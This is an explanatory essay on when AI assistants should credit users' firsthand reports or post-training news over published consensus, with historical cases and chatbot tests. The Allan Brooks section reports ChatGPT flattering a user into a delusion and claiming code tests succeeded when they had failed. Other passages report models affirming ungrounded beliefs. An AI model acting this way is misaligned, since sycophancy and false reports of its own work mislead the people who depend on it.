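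Defenders can answer that the division requires only a description that the user and the assistant can both accept while they disagree about the cause, such as "a man stumbled" or "my legs ache today". That description can include some interpretation. The user's authority is strongest for a present feeling and weaker for a pattern they remember. SAMSON shows that the division is workable. Its only measure of symptoms was the participants' own daily scores, and the only thing participants weren't told was what was in the bottle.

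Some causes seem to need no research. A person who touches a hot stove knows what burned them, and an assistant has no reason to ask for a controlled trial. The cause is clear because a hot stove also burns people who thought it was off, leaves a blister that others can see, and does the same to anyone who touches it. Immediate pain and certainty would not be enough, since people who blame a router may also feel ill within minutes and be certain. The defender can therefore accept the user's authority over the cause of the burn, because everyday experience already provides the comparison. In less obvious cases, an assistant can ask whether the effect has ever come as a surprise. For the man who reacted to beer but not to alcohol in sauces, the answer made alcohol a less likely cause.

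### Sympathy and agreement

"Your symptoms are real, but the tablet isn't causing them" may be accurate and still sound like a polite way of saying that the problem is in the user's head. A user whom doctors have dismissed for years has good reason to hear it that way. Citing large trials may not help, since Howard and colleagues observe that placebo-controlled results from even tens of thousands of other people do little to reassure someone with side effects.

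Defenders reply that the assistant should do more than acknowledge the symptom. De Vocht and Röösli cite the conclusion of a Swiss counseling project for people who blamed their symptoms on electromagnetic fields, that care should focus on treating the illness whatever the patient thinks caused it. They add that families and employers should make reasonable adjustments in either case. An assistant can help with a user's headache before discussing whether a router caused it, and can explain how certain the findings are and whom the studies covered. It might also suggest that a statin user ask a doctor about a trial like SAMSON, which gave each participant their own results.

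Too much sympathy creates the opposite risk. *Position* (2026) describes families who said that a user had come to treat an assistant's ordinary supportive language as part of the evidence for an increasingly detached view of reality. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models playing a clinician adopted a condition the researchers had made up, and changed their diagnosis when the patient blamed an unrelated organ. OpenAI has made a version of this separation its policy. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* tells the model to show empathy toward people who show signs of delusion, but to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be related to their distress.

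The policy is easiest to follow when research has ruled out the user's explanation, as it very nearly has for the claim that the router causes headaches within minutes. It is harder to apply to the user who blames a tablet for ringing ears. If the tablet's trials were too small to detect the effect, the assistant has no finding to defer to, and most of the evidence about the cause comes from patients, whose judgments about causes the policy discounts. The assistant could say that the cause is unknown, but a user deciding whether to take tomorrow's tablet needs at least a rough probability that the tablet is responsible, and the policy doesn't provide one.

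## Cases in which witnesses were right and the experts wrong

That probability would be easier to guess if we knew how often people are right when they contradict the experts because of something they saw or felt. A defender of the published record expects this to be rare, while someone who believes users by default expects it to be fairly common. With statins, routers and the MMR vaccine, the tests mostly contradicted the witnesses. In the four cases below, the evidence mostly supported the witnesses, although they were seldom right about everything.

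### Late periods after a vaccine

Early in 2021, people began to report late or unusually heavy periods after COVID-19 vaccination. The vaccine trials had not recorded participants' menstrual cycles, so they could neither confirm nor contradict these reports. Britain's medicines regulator concluded that the reports it had received did not support a link, because they were few compared with the number of people vaccinated and because menstrual problems are common anyway. This reasoning was sensible up to a point, but the low count was weak evidence, because most people never tell a regulator about a late period and nobody knew how many reports to expect if the vaccines did have an effect.

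In *Investigating trends in those who experience menstrual bleeding changes after SARS-CoV-2 vaccination*, Lee, Junkins and colleagues (2022) report a web survey, run from April to June 2021, of 39,129 vaccinated people who had not had COVID-19. According to a summary of the results in *COVID-19 and abnormal uterine bleeding*, 42 percent of those with regular cycles bled more heavily than usual after vaccination, while 44 percent noticed no change.

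These figures don't show how often vaccination changes a period. The subject was already in the news, and people who had noticed something had more reason to respond. The survey also had no unvaccinated comparison group, which matters because periods vary a lot. In a separate study of 9,555 people who kept records in an app, about 34.5 percent of the unvaccinated participants reported an increase in bleeding. The survey's answers from people who normally don't bleed are more informative. Sixty-six percent of the postmenopausal respondents reported bleeding, which is harder to explain as ordinary variation, though those who had bled also had a strong reason to respond.

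Edelman and colleagues avoided most of these problems by using cycle-tracking records from 19,622 people worldwide, 14,936 of them vaccinated. The review *Menstrual disorders following COVID-19 vaccination* reports that cycles lengthened by 0.71 days with the first dose (99.3 percent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.96) and 0.56 days with the second, compared with the unvaccinated group. Gibson and colleagues, in *Covid-19 vaccination and menstrual cycle length in the Apple Women's Health Study*, compared people's cycles before and after vaccination. They found increases of 0.50 days with the first dose of an mRNA vaccine (Pfizer's or Moderna's), 0.39 days with the second, and 1.26 days with the single-dose Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Cycles then returned to their earlier length. *Older adolescents and young adults may be at higher risk* (Payne, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a small,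 temporary increase as the consistent finding in adult women.

The witnesses were right that vaccination can change the menstrual cycle, and the average change was small. Some people could still have had larger changes. The average would be 0.7 days if everyone's next period came 17 hours late, but also if one person in ten had a period a week late and nobody else's changed. Trogstad and colleagues, whose study is in the review, found more short intervals as well as more long ones, and these partly cancel out in an average.

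The evidence on heavy bleeding is more mixed. In the app study of 9,555 people, vaccinated and unvaccinated participants did not differ in their number of heavy bleeding days. The European Medicines Agency's safety committee still judged that a causal link with the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines was at least a reasonable possibility. In October 2022, 18 months after Lee and colleagues opened their survey, the committee recommended listing heavy menstrual bleeding as a side effect of unknown frequency.

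### What "no evidence" can mean

In August 2022, three weeks after the survey results came out, Sarfraz, Sarfraz and colleagues (2022) still introduced their own small survey, *Menstrual irregularities following COVID-19 vaccination*, with the statement "There is no clear evidence of COVID-19 vaccine-induced menstrual irregularities." Sentences like this are common in medicine and can describe two very different situations. Researchers may have looked in a way that would probably have revealed an effect and found nothing, which is evidence against an effect. Or nobody may have looked properly, in which case there is no evidence either way.

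Even a study on the right question may be too small to settle it. Suppose the length of a person's cycle changes from one month to the next with a standard deviation of 5 days, and researchers compare 50 vaccinated people with 50 unvaccinated ones. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

5 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 1 day.

If the true effect is 0.7 days, researchers using the usual 5 percent threshold would report "no significant difference" about nine times in ten. With 5,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to 0.1 days and they would almost never miss the effect. A user with one late period, or a doctor who has seen twenty such patients, has even less evidence than the small study provides.

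The number of official reports can mislead in the same way. *SARS-CoV-2 Vaccines and Adverse Effects in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, an Italian study of 100 vaccinated women, notes that Italy's medicines agency had registered no specific reports of menstrual changes, although doctors were seeing them. An assistant that searched the agency's published lists would have found no such reports and could easily have concluded that the changes weren't happening.

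The Danish MMR study would almost certainly have detected a substantial increase in autism, so its result is much closer to evidence of no effect than the lack of data on COVID vaccines and periods was in early 2021. An assistant that says "there is no evidence" in both cases is accurate, but it hides the difference the user most needs to know. About periods, it could have said that the vaccine trials had not recorded menstrual cycles and that nobody yet knew whether the vaccines affected them.

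### Still ill after two weeks

On long COVID, patients contradicted the answer that the sources gave. After a mission to China in February 2020, the World Health Organization reported, from preliminary data, a median recovery time of about two weeks in mild cases. The public message became simpler, and McCorkell, Assaf and colleagues (2021), in *Patient-Led Research Collaborative*, describe it as a false narrative that most infected people would recover within two weeks.

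The original figure was reasonable for its date, because doctors had known about the disease for only about two months and could hardly have observed an illness that lasted six months. But a median of two weeks means that about half of patients with mild cases take at least that long to recover, and it doesn't show how long the slowest take. The figure was far from enough evidence for a doctor in May to tell a patient that they could not still be ill.

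On April 13, 2020, Fiona Lowenstein described slow recoveries from COVID-19 in an op-ed in *The New York Times*, and thousands of people joined a support group that Lowenstein's organization ran. *How and why patients made Long Covid* (Callard and Perego, 2021) describes how patients, many of whom had started with "mild" illness, found one another on Twitter, compared their symptoms and named the condition. Within a few months, the term had reached clinics and policymakers. British guidance came to distinguish symptoms that last 4 to 12 weeks from those that last longer, according to *LOng COvid Multidisciplinary consortium Optimising Treatments and servIces acrOss the NHS (LOCOMOTION)*, the plan for a study of long COVID clinics. In July 2021, *The teachings of Long COVID* (Alwan, 2021) cited official estimates that about 1 person in 7 had long COVID three months after infection. Estimates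 have since varied widely because they depend on which symptoms researchers count and whom they use for comparison.

These patients had an advantage over the people who reported changes in their periods. Someone who is still breathless in week eight knows how long they have been breathless, and one such person is enough, without a control group, to refute the claim that mild cases always clear up in two weeks. Showing that the virus is responsible does require a control group, because fatigue and poor sleep are common among people who have never had COVID-19. In the spring of 2020, many patients could not get a test to show that they had been infected. Alwan, who both had long COVID and studied it, warned that the term might cover several illnesses and that the mechanisms were still largely unknown.

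According to the plan for the clinic study, health professionals who thought of COVID-19 as a short illness had disbelieved or dismissed patients. Much of the early history comes from patients, including Callard and Perego, so it's hard to know how common disbelief was. Many of the people who fell ill were also health professionals, so patients and experts were not entirely separate groups.

### Three weeks that became 26 years

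In early May 1986, rain brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills of northern and western Britain. On June 20 the Ministry of Agriculture banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales, and said the ban would last three weeks.

Nisbet (2026) explains in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* where the three weeks came from. The legal limit was 1,000 becquerels per kilogram of meat (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), and lamb from the Cumbrian hills had measured 1,500 in May. A lamb gets rid of half its caesium every 12 days, so in 21 days the level falls by a factor of 2^(21/12), or about 3.4. Even a lamb that started at 3,300 would end up under the limit.

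The calculation would have been correct if the lambs had stopped eating caesium. Officials expected the soil to bind the caesium before new grass could absorb it, as happens in the lowland clay where scientists had studied it. But the hills are mostly acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass absorbed it, the sheep ate the grass, and the lambs stayed contaminated. On July 24 the government made the ban indefinite. Restrictions across the United Kingdom initially covered more than 4 million sheep, and the last ones ended on June 1, 2012.

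The prediction of three weeks was badly wrong, but comparing it with the 26 years the restrictions lasted overstates the scientific error. By August 1990, about 90 percent of the affected farms in England and Wales were already free of restrictions. The government released the last farms after it had reconsidered the fixed limit and estimated the actual risk to people who ate the meat. The average dose for the more highly exposed consumers was less than a tenth of the benchmark of 1 millisievert a year. If officials had assessed the risk this way earlier, the restrictions might have ended sooner.

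The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the Cumbrian farmers for *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). He does not report that they predicted years of contamination, but his study is often retold as if they had foreseen all of this. Waldman, for example, writes in *The Physicist and the Shepherd* that they made that prediction. Some scientists, who were ecologists, told Wynne that they had known the caesium would persist and had warned the government at the time.

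Researchers wanted to find out whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would keep caesium out of the grass. They spread different amounts on different plots of hillside, fenced sheep in on each plot, and planned to compare them with sheep on untreated land. The farmers, who knew sheep, objected that hill sheep are used to roaming open ground and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The researchers went ahead, but according to Wynne they later quietly abandoned the work for the reasons the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer. One farmer said there was so little of this grass that it would "be reduced to a desert in days".

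The farmers were less accurate about the source of the caesium. Many blamed Sellafield, a nuclear complex on the nearby coast, where a reactor had burned in 1957 and the authorities had hidden how serious the fire was. Scientists replied with complete confidence that they could identify the source from the ratio of two forms of caesium, one of which decays much faster than the other. Fresh fallout from Chernobyl had about twice as much of the slower form as of the faster one, and old material from Sellafield had about ten times as much. The scientists later conceded that only about half the caesium on the hills was from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

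Farmers who said that some of the contamination predated Chernobyl were therefore right, and those who said that none of it came from Chernobyl were wrong. The farmers were much less reliable about isotopes than about fences. One had noticed that the steam from Sellafield's cooling towers met the hills just where the radiation was highest. Wynne describes the idea that the steam had left the deposits as apparently unfounded, though he adds that scientists took fallout from low cloud and mist seriously.

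Wynne set out to explain why the farmers distrusted the scientists, not to count how often each side was right. His account of the bentonite experiment is convincing because the farmers predicted what would go wrong. Most of their other complaints have no such test.

### Stones out of a clear sky

On September 13, 1768, harvesters near Lucé in northwestern France heard thunderclaps and a loud hissing, looked up, and saw a stone plunge into a field. They found it half buried and too hot to pick up. A clergyman sent a piece to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris, which asked three chemists to examine it, including the young Antoine Lavoisier. *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research* (Marvin, 2007) reports that the chemists decided the stone had not fallen, but was sandstone rich in pyrite, a compound of iron and sulfur, that lightning had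 struck on the ground. When a very similar stone arrived from Normandy, also said to have fallen, they concluded only that lightning must be more likely to strike rocks containing pyrite.

The chemists had some excuse. Country people across Europe treasured "lightning-stones", which they believed fell with thunderbolts. The sociologist Ron Westrum explains in *Lightning-Stones* (1978) that scholars had already identified one kind as fossils and another as prehistoric tools. A third kind, a pyrite with a black crust, included some real meteorites, but by then no scholar wanted to look foolish by believing that another lightning-stone had fallen from the sky. Isaac Newton had also argued that the space between the planets must be almost empty, so a stone seemed to have nowhere to come from.

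The Academy was more careful than its reputation suggests. By the time it published its yearly history in 1772, it had a third stone, from another part of France. In an unsigned note in that volume, the writer declined to conclude that thunder had produced the stones, remarked on how closely they resembled one another, and asked physicists to send in anything new. But people remembered the chemists' report instead. In *'External' Influences on the Meteorite Controversy*, Westrum points out that an Academy member who later opposed meteorites spoke only for himself.

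Denying that stones fell from the sky became harder to defend after July 24, 1790, when a fireball exploded over southwestern France and stones fell around the village of Barbotan. A mayor sent in a notarized statement that at least 300 citizens had witnessed the fall. The editor who printed it called the event "a physically impossible phenomenon" and was sorry to see a whole town council vouch for a folk tale. Six years later, the editors of another journal gave a better argument. They wrote that such an explosion stuns people and makes them think it happened right beside them, so they run out, find some blackish stone, and declare that it has just fallen. Once the story spreads, the editors argued, everybody searches and thousands of stones turn up.

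This objection is serious because it would explain any number of sincere reports. The German physicist Ernst Chladni could not fully answer it in 1794, when he argued in a short book that stones and lumps of iron do fall from space. He relied on 18 historical reports of falls, which were so alike across countries and centuries that he thought the witnesses must be telling the truth. Chladni had not visited the site of a fall or interviewed anyone who saw one, as the historian Matthieu Gounelle observes in Smithsonian Magazine. Edward Howard's chemical analyses persuaded more people. In 1802 he showed that stones from several falls resembled each other and differed from known rocks on Earth, and that their metal grains contained nickel, as did the mysterious lumps of iron Chladni had described.

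On April 26, 1803, nearly 3,000 stones fell around L'Aigle in Normandy, and the government sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. *Meteorolite*, an 1815 Encyclopaedia Britannica article, includes much of his report. Biot began at Alençon, 15 leagues (about 60 kilometers) from L'Aigle, and questioned people as he traveled to check who had seen the fireball and heard the explosion, and from where. Nearly all the inhabitants of some twenty hamlets told him they had seen stones fall.

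He also mapped the stones. They lay within an ellipse about two and a half leagues long and one league wide, with the heaviest at one end and the lightest at the other. He found no stones outside the ellipse, and nobody there who claimed to have seen one fall. The district's mines, forges and mineral collections had never contained anything like the stones. The witnesses included priests, soldiers, workmen and peasants, who had no common interest in the story.

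These details answer the objection about people who run out and find a black stone. Excited searchers would have picked up ordinary local rocks, and a rumor would not have produced finds confined to an ellipse and sorted by weight. Biot's evidence persuaded the last doubters, nearly 35 years after the harvesters at Lucé saw a stone fall. The witnesses had been right that the stones fell, but their accounts were less helpful in explaining where the stones came from. Scientists argued about that long afterward, and until about 1860 some still thought that volcanoes on the moon had thrown them out.

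### What the cases have in common

In all four cases, the experts had little or no data on the exact question. The vaccine trials had not recorded menstrual cycles. The first figures for recovery from COVID-19 came from an outbreak too recent for anyone to have seen a long illness. The caesium model was based on the wrong kind of soil. The French chemists had a theory about where stones could come from but had never studied a meteorite fall. Each time, the experts were confident in what they had inferred from a related subject, and outsiders would have found it hard to distinguish that confidence from confidence based on measurement.

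The parents who blamed the MMR vaccine, unlike the witnesses who turned out to be right, faced a consensus based on research into the exact point in dispute. Otherwise the two groups looked much alike. The parents were numerous and had watched their own children. The people who stopped taking statins were also numerous and had firsthand experience. In the cases covered here, then, the number and sincerity of witnesses don't distinguish those who were right from those who were wrong.

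The witnesses' independence also varied. The stones that reached Paris from three distant parts of France were good evidence because they matched and the people who found them had not heard of each other. People with long COVID found one another online and could have picked up each other's explanations, but they could hardly have picked up being ill in the eighth week that way. Lee and colleagues' respondents had mostly had the chance to read about the subject before they answered. The Cumbrian farmers were a small community who talked to each other constantly. Counting how many of them agreed would add little, since any one experienced farmer could have explained what happens to a hill sheep behind a fence.

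Direct observation is a better guide, but it helps more in judging particular claims than in judging people. The witnesses were most reliable about what they had seen, felt, or learned from years of doing the same job. They were less reliable about causes, as when they said where the caesium came from or that thunder had made the stones. This fits the view that an assistant should separate what a user observed from what caused it. The menstrual case fits less neatly because the witnesses' causal claim was right in general, although the cohort studies don't show which of the reported changes the vaccine caused.

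In most of these cases some experts agreed with the witnesses before the matter was settled. Ecologists had warned about the caesium, doctors were among the first people with long COVID, and a French geologist, Jean-Étienne Guettard, had accepted that stones could rain from the sky more than twenty years before Chladni's book. An assistant that looks only for the majority view would miss these experts. If it searches for them, it may find that someone qualified has already defended a user's odd-sounding claim and given a reason for it.

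The cases also support judging a published denial by whether the research behind it could have detected what the user reports. An assistant can do this without judging the user. But a gap in the research doesn't show that the user is right. Hardly anyone had measured caesium on the high Cumbrian hills before 1986, so the existing data could not rule out either the true explanation or the farmer's mistaken theory about the cooling towers.

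### The claims nobody remembers

People tell these four stories because the witnesses turned out to be right. If the fenced sheep had thrived, Wynne would have had no reason to mention the farmers' objection, and historians of science would not write about a village whose fallen stones turned out to be old axe heads. So we can't tell from these cases how often witnesses are right. The same four stories could come from 8 claims, a success rate of 50 percent, or from 8,000, a rate of 0.05 percent.

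A few mistaken reports are still known, usually because they help explain a case in which witnesses were right. We know about the fossils and stone tools because they made scholars distrust reports of real meteorites. Marvin mentions that people had also reported rains of blood, milk, wool and flesh, which scholars had learned to dismiss along with the stones. True reports have been lost too. Encyclopaedia Britannica suggested in 1815 that many accounts of falling stones had been forgotten because the learned had treated them with contempt. We therefore don't know how many reports were right or how many were wrong, and we have no reason to expect the missing cases to balance out.

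Adding the cases that went against the witnesses wouldn't help, because claims that are tested in a good experiment are unusual, whatever the result. Researchers tested complaints about statins and electromagnetic fields because so many people had made them. Most of what people tell each other about a tablet, a field or an engine is never tested that way.

Even with complete records, deciding what to count would be hard. The Cumbrian farmers were right about the fences, partly right about Sellafield, and later got credit for a forecast that Wynne doesn't report. That could count as one success or as several claims with different results. Thousands of people said that a vaccine had changed their periods. Their general claim could count as one success, but nobody can say how many of them were right about their own bodies.

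A useful count would have to record claims before the answer was known, then follow all of them, including the dull ones. Nobody appears to have done this for firsthand claims in general. Drug regulators come closest, because they log reports of suspected side effects as they arrive. One analysis in the review of menstrual disorders drew on 24,090 such reports. But regulators try to establish whether a drug can cause an effect, and rarely check whether it did in each person who reported one. Companies that run AI assistants also receive firsthand claims before anyone knows the answer, but they seldom learn whether those claims were right.

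## Events and discoveries newer than the assistant's training

Sometimes a user disagrees with an assistant because the user has read news published after the assistant was trained. The user then agrees with the current consensus, while the assistant repeats one that is a year or two old. These cases should be the easiest to get right, since most assistants can search the web.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

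On January 3, 2026, US forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* summarizes the test. Wired used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because most people use those, and added Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers.

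When Wired asked chatbots about Maduro's removal from power, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." It said Maduro was still in power and blamed the user's supposed confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity also rejected the premise and suggested the user had seen misinformation. Claude balked at first, then searched. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Gary Marcus notes that Claude and Google both got the news right, and that accurate reports were already available when Wired asked.

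The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Its training data would contain no mention of the raid whether or not it took place, so the absence was not evidence either way. The model could reasonably have considered the raid unlikely, because foreign armies rarely capture presidents, but nothing it had learned justified a flat denial. Wired based its question on news reports, but a Caracas resident with firsthand knowledge of the explosions would have met the same gap in the model's knowledge.

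Wired called the wrong answers expected behavior for models with a knowledge cutoff. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, two days after the raid, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search.

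Searching costs money and makes users wait, so most services don't do it for every question. An automated system decides from the prompt and its context whether the model should search, and companies don't disclose how that system works. It can wrongly treat a question about today as one the training data can answer. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged one question as "likely fraud", which may have led it to use less computing power on the answer. The Tow Center called a failure like this a product defect, since these companies advertise that their products search for current information.

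One retest can't fully establish that diagnosis. Marcus got a correct answer from ChatGPT only a couple of hours after Wired's test, and suspected that OpenAI had already patched this particular problem. Far more coverage was also available by January 5. But Claude found the news on the morning of the raid, so a search would have been enough.

### Old answers with new dates

In April 2026, In That Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* described a long argument with ChatGPT, which still denied that the United States had captured Maduro. In August, tuenews' *AI often gives incorrect answers* reported that a chatbot had said Bashar al-Assad was Syria's president long after Ahmed al-Sharaa replaced him. When Oula Mahfouz, who works for the site, pointed out the error, the chatbot repeated it. It gave the current answer only when she explicitly asked for a correction. DW reported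 that in a 2025 study by public broadcasters, an assistant said Olaf Scholz was Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over.

A rough calculation shows how little an assistant should trust its memory of facts that can change after its training cutoff. Suppose that national leaders leave office at a steady rate and last five years on average. Sixteen months after the cutoff, about 23 percent of the leaders the assistant remembers will have left. If a user says that one of them has left, and people are 20 times as likely to say so when it's true as when it's false, the user is about 86 percent likely to be right before anybody searches. This reasoning doesn't support a user who says that a war ended in 1944 when the assistant remembers 1945, because that date can't have changed since the cutoff.

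Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* describes a broader test from July 2026. The tester put 50 questions to 15 assistants in both German and English. Forty-four questions concerned facts that had recently changed, such as prices, laws and officeholders. The other six were controls about facts that had not changed. One control concerned a German broadcasting fee that a commission had recommended raising, though nobody had enacted the increase.

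No assistant invented a change in any of the 195 answers to the control questions. Of the 1,320 answers about facts that had changed, 242 (18 percent) were outdated or wrong. The site's own figure of 16 percent includes the controls in the total. Some answers presented old information as current under a new date. For example, Mistral's assistant gave 49 euros as the 2026 price of a German rail pass that by then cost 63.

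Six controls are too few to show that assistants never invent changes, and the site writes for people who sell search marketing. Still, all the errors were on facts that had changed, which matters for an assistant about to tell a user "no, that hasn't changed." Out of 100 answers each, Claude gave no wrong or outdated ones, ChatGPT gave 8 and Microsoft's Copilot gave 52. The site credits the best results to searching on every question, but Copilot visibly ran searches too.

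*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how an assistant can search and still be wrong. For two weeks in February 2026, the researchers gave six chatbots multiple-choice questions drawn from that day's BBC reports in six languages. The top four answered more than 90 percent correctly. When the researchers turned off web search, accuracy fell to between 51 and 61 percent on questions with five options. With search on, over 70 percent of the errors came from finding the wrong source or failing to find relevant content. Given a correct source, the chatbots almost always extracted the right answer.

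When the researchers removed the answer options from a later day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percent on average. A user with local news from a small outlet would probably fare even worse, because small outlets are harder to find online than the BBC. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, where they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

### When the textbook is wrong

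A claim that contradicts a textbook is easier to dismiss than news about presidents, which at least looks like something that could change. Until October 2026, computer scientists widely assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which can be described as a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule lists three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of those switches is in its listed position. The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

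Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, and each extra switch doubles the number. Some methods are faster than trying every setting, but under ETH the time needed must still grow exponentially. Formally, ETH is the hypothesis that there is a constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n switches needs at least 2^(cn) time.

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a proof written by an AI model. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a much smaller factor, the new algorithm takes time

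2^O(n × log log n / √(log n)).

The O allows for a constant multiplier, but the fraction (log log n)/√(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows. The exponent therefore eventually drops below cn for any proposed c, so no c can satisfy ETH. The fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it's about 0.66 when n is 2^100 and 0.13 when n is 2^10,000. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that on any input that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm tries every setting. A user who reported that 3-SAT programs had become no faster and a user who said that ETH was false would both be right.

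A model trained earlier and answering from memory would probably tell the second user they were mistaken, though even the old record didn't justify that. Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, called the idea behind such hypotheses a reasonable conjecture. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in several strong assumptions, including a stronger version of ETH and the Unique Games Conjecture, but that computer scientists probably wouldn't disprove them soon. Ten years later, in a single month, OpenAI's models refuted both ETH and the stronger version and proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists the Unique Games Conjecture among 372 major problems that OpenAI released solutions to in one night. An assistant that learned the subject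 in 2025 would wrongly treat many of these problems as open.

OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Anybody can download it and run the check again. A person still has to make sure that the theorem proved in Lean is the one people care about, and Szeider checked that too. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute ETH. Once the assistant has the Lean proof and Szeider's check, the user's honesty and training no longer affect how likely the claim is to be true.

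Machine checking matters more when people can't follow the argument. Xu Yue (2026) reports in *China Science Daily* (*OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*) that Impagliazzo found the first version of the refutation OpenAI sent him completely unreadable. He and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, joined the effort to understand and verify the refutation. OpenAI didn't pay them or require them to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Two other researchers soon posted simpler proofs.

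Most people will still take someone else's word that the result is correct. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), written a week before the ETH announcement, Fortnow explained that he assumes a new proof is wrong until something convinces him, but sometimes has to trust the authors and other readers. He accepted that ETH was false without verifying the proof himself. This trust is reasonable because anyone who doubts the result can check the proof, and many people have a reason to look for a mistake.

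A user can also report a new result correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Somebody who read that ETH had been refuted might conclude that every problem in the class NP now has a fast algorithm. Xu calls the result an important step toward settling whether P equals NP, which would encourage that conclusion. Fortnow points out that the new algorithm gives nothing new for other well-known problems in the class, such as the Traveling Salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The assistant should accept that ETH has been refuted but explain that this doesn't give every NP problem a fast algorithm.

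### Allan Brooks's new mathematics

ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian recruiter who had not finished high school, that he had made a great discovery, and he also told people that the textbooks were wrong. On May 6, 2025, about a week after OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. The conversation moved on to an idea that numbers change over time, which ChatGPT called revolutionary. A *New York Times* investigation, republished as DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, found that he spent 300 hours on the chat over 21 days. He wrote about 90,000 words, and ChatGPT produced more than a million.

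Brooks had doubts throughout. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. The repeated reassurances gave him no further evidence, because ChatGPT, like Goldman's non-discriminating reflector, would have reassured him whether or not the mathematics was sound.

ChatGPT also told Brooks that tests had confirmed the theory. It first wrote real programs to break encryption, and when these made little progress, it reported success anyway. Brooks couldn't read the code. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the *Times*, said that a language model asked for code to verify something will often cheat. He also saw that the material mixed precise mathematical terms with looser meanings of the same words.

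On ChatGPT's advice, Brooks warned security agencies that he could break the codes protecting banks and governments. Anybody could easily have tested that claim by giving him an encrypted message to read. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), one cryptography expert sent him puzzles to crack, then stopped responding. Nobody else replied, and ChatGPT told him the silence was because his findings were so serious.

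Brooks stopped believing on May 24, after he consulted Google's Gemini. The *Times* attributes Gemini's better answer to its starting without the earlier conversation. When reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude parts of the ChatGPT conversation to continue, both produced encouragement much like ChatGPT's. But Milton describes an earlier check in which Gemini replied that if the theory were viable, Brooks would be an almost unprecedented genius. Brooks realized that his first questions had been leading, so on May 24 he opened a new chat and asked, as a hypothetical, how likely it was that such a discovery was wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He spent half an hour passing each chatbot's replies to the other until ChatGPT replied that none of it was true. In November he sued OpenAI.

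Gemini was right about Brooks's claim, but it had only estimated how often claims like his turn out to be true. A similar answer in late October 2026 would have misled somebody who reported that ETH had been disproved. Both claims contradict what specialists had long believed, and an AI produced much of the supporting work for each. But anyone can run the check on the ETH proof without trusting the person who mentions it, while Brooks had only ChatGPT's output as evidence that the tests had succeeded, and nobody had checked any of the work.

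### Searching before disagreeing

An assistant should search before it contradicts a user about anything that could have changed or been discovered since its training cutoff, such as officeholders, prices, laws, product versions, drug leaflets and the status of open problems. It doesn't need to search to correct simple arithmetic, and a search will rarely help with the farmer's bottom field, because nobody has written about it.

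This rule avoids much of the searching an assistant would do if it searched on every question, because conflicts between a user's statement and the answer the model is about to give are much less common than ordinary questions. Such a conflict is also a more direct sign that the model needs fresh information than the prompt alone, which current systems use to try to predict that need. Under this rule, ChatGPT would have searched as soon as it had drafted "That didn't happen" in reply to Wired's question.

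The assistant then has to judge how strong the evidence from its search results is. Several hours after a supposed US raid on a foreign capital, a lack of reports is strong evidence against the raid, but it would be little evidence against a road closure in a small town. The age of a page matters too, since a profile that calls Maduro president may have been accurate when it was written.

Searching can also mislead when a false story is new. The British fact-checking group Full Fact asked Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before publishing articles that debunked them. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. In one case, several models accepted a fake photograph of a broken airplane window as real, then gave correct answers after Full Fact published its article. Google objected that the test used outdated models, and OpenAI said it didn't reproduce the usual ChatGPT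 experience. The results still suggest that in the first hours of a story, an assistant should tell the user how early the reports are and who has confirmed them.

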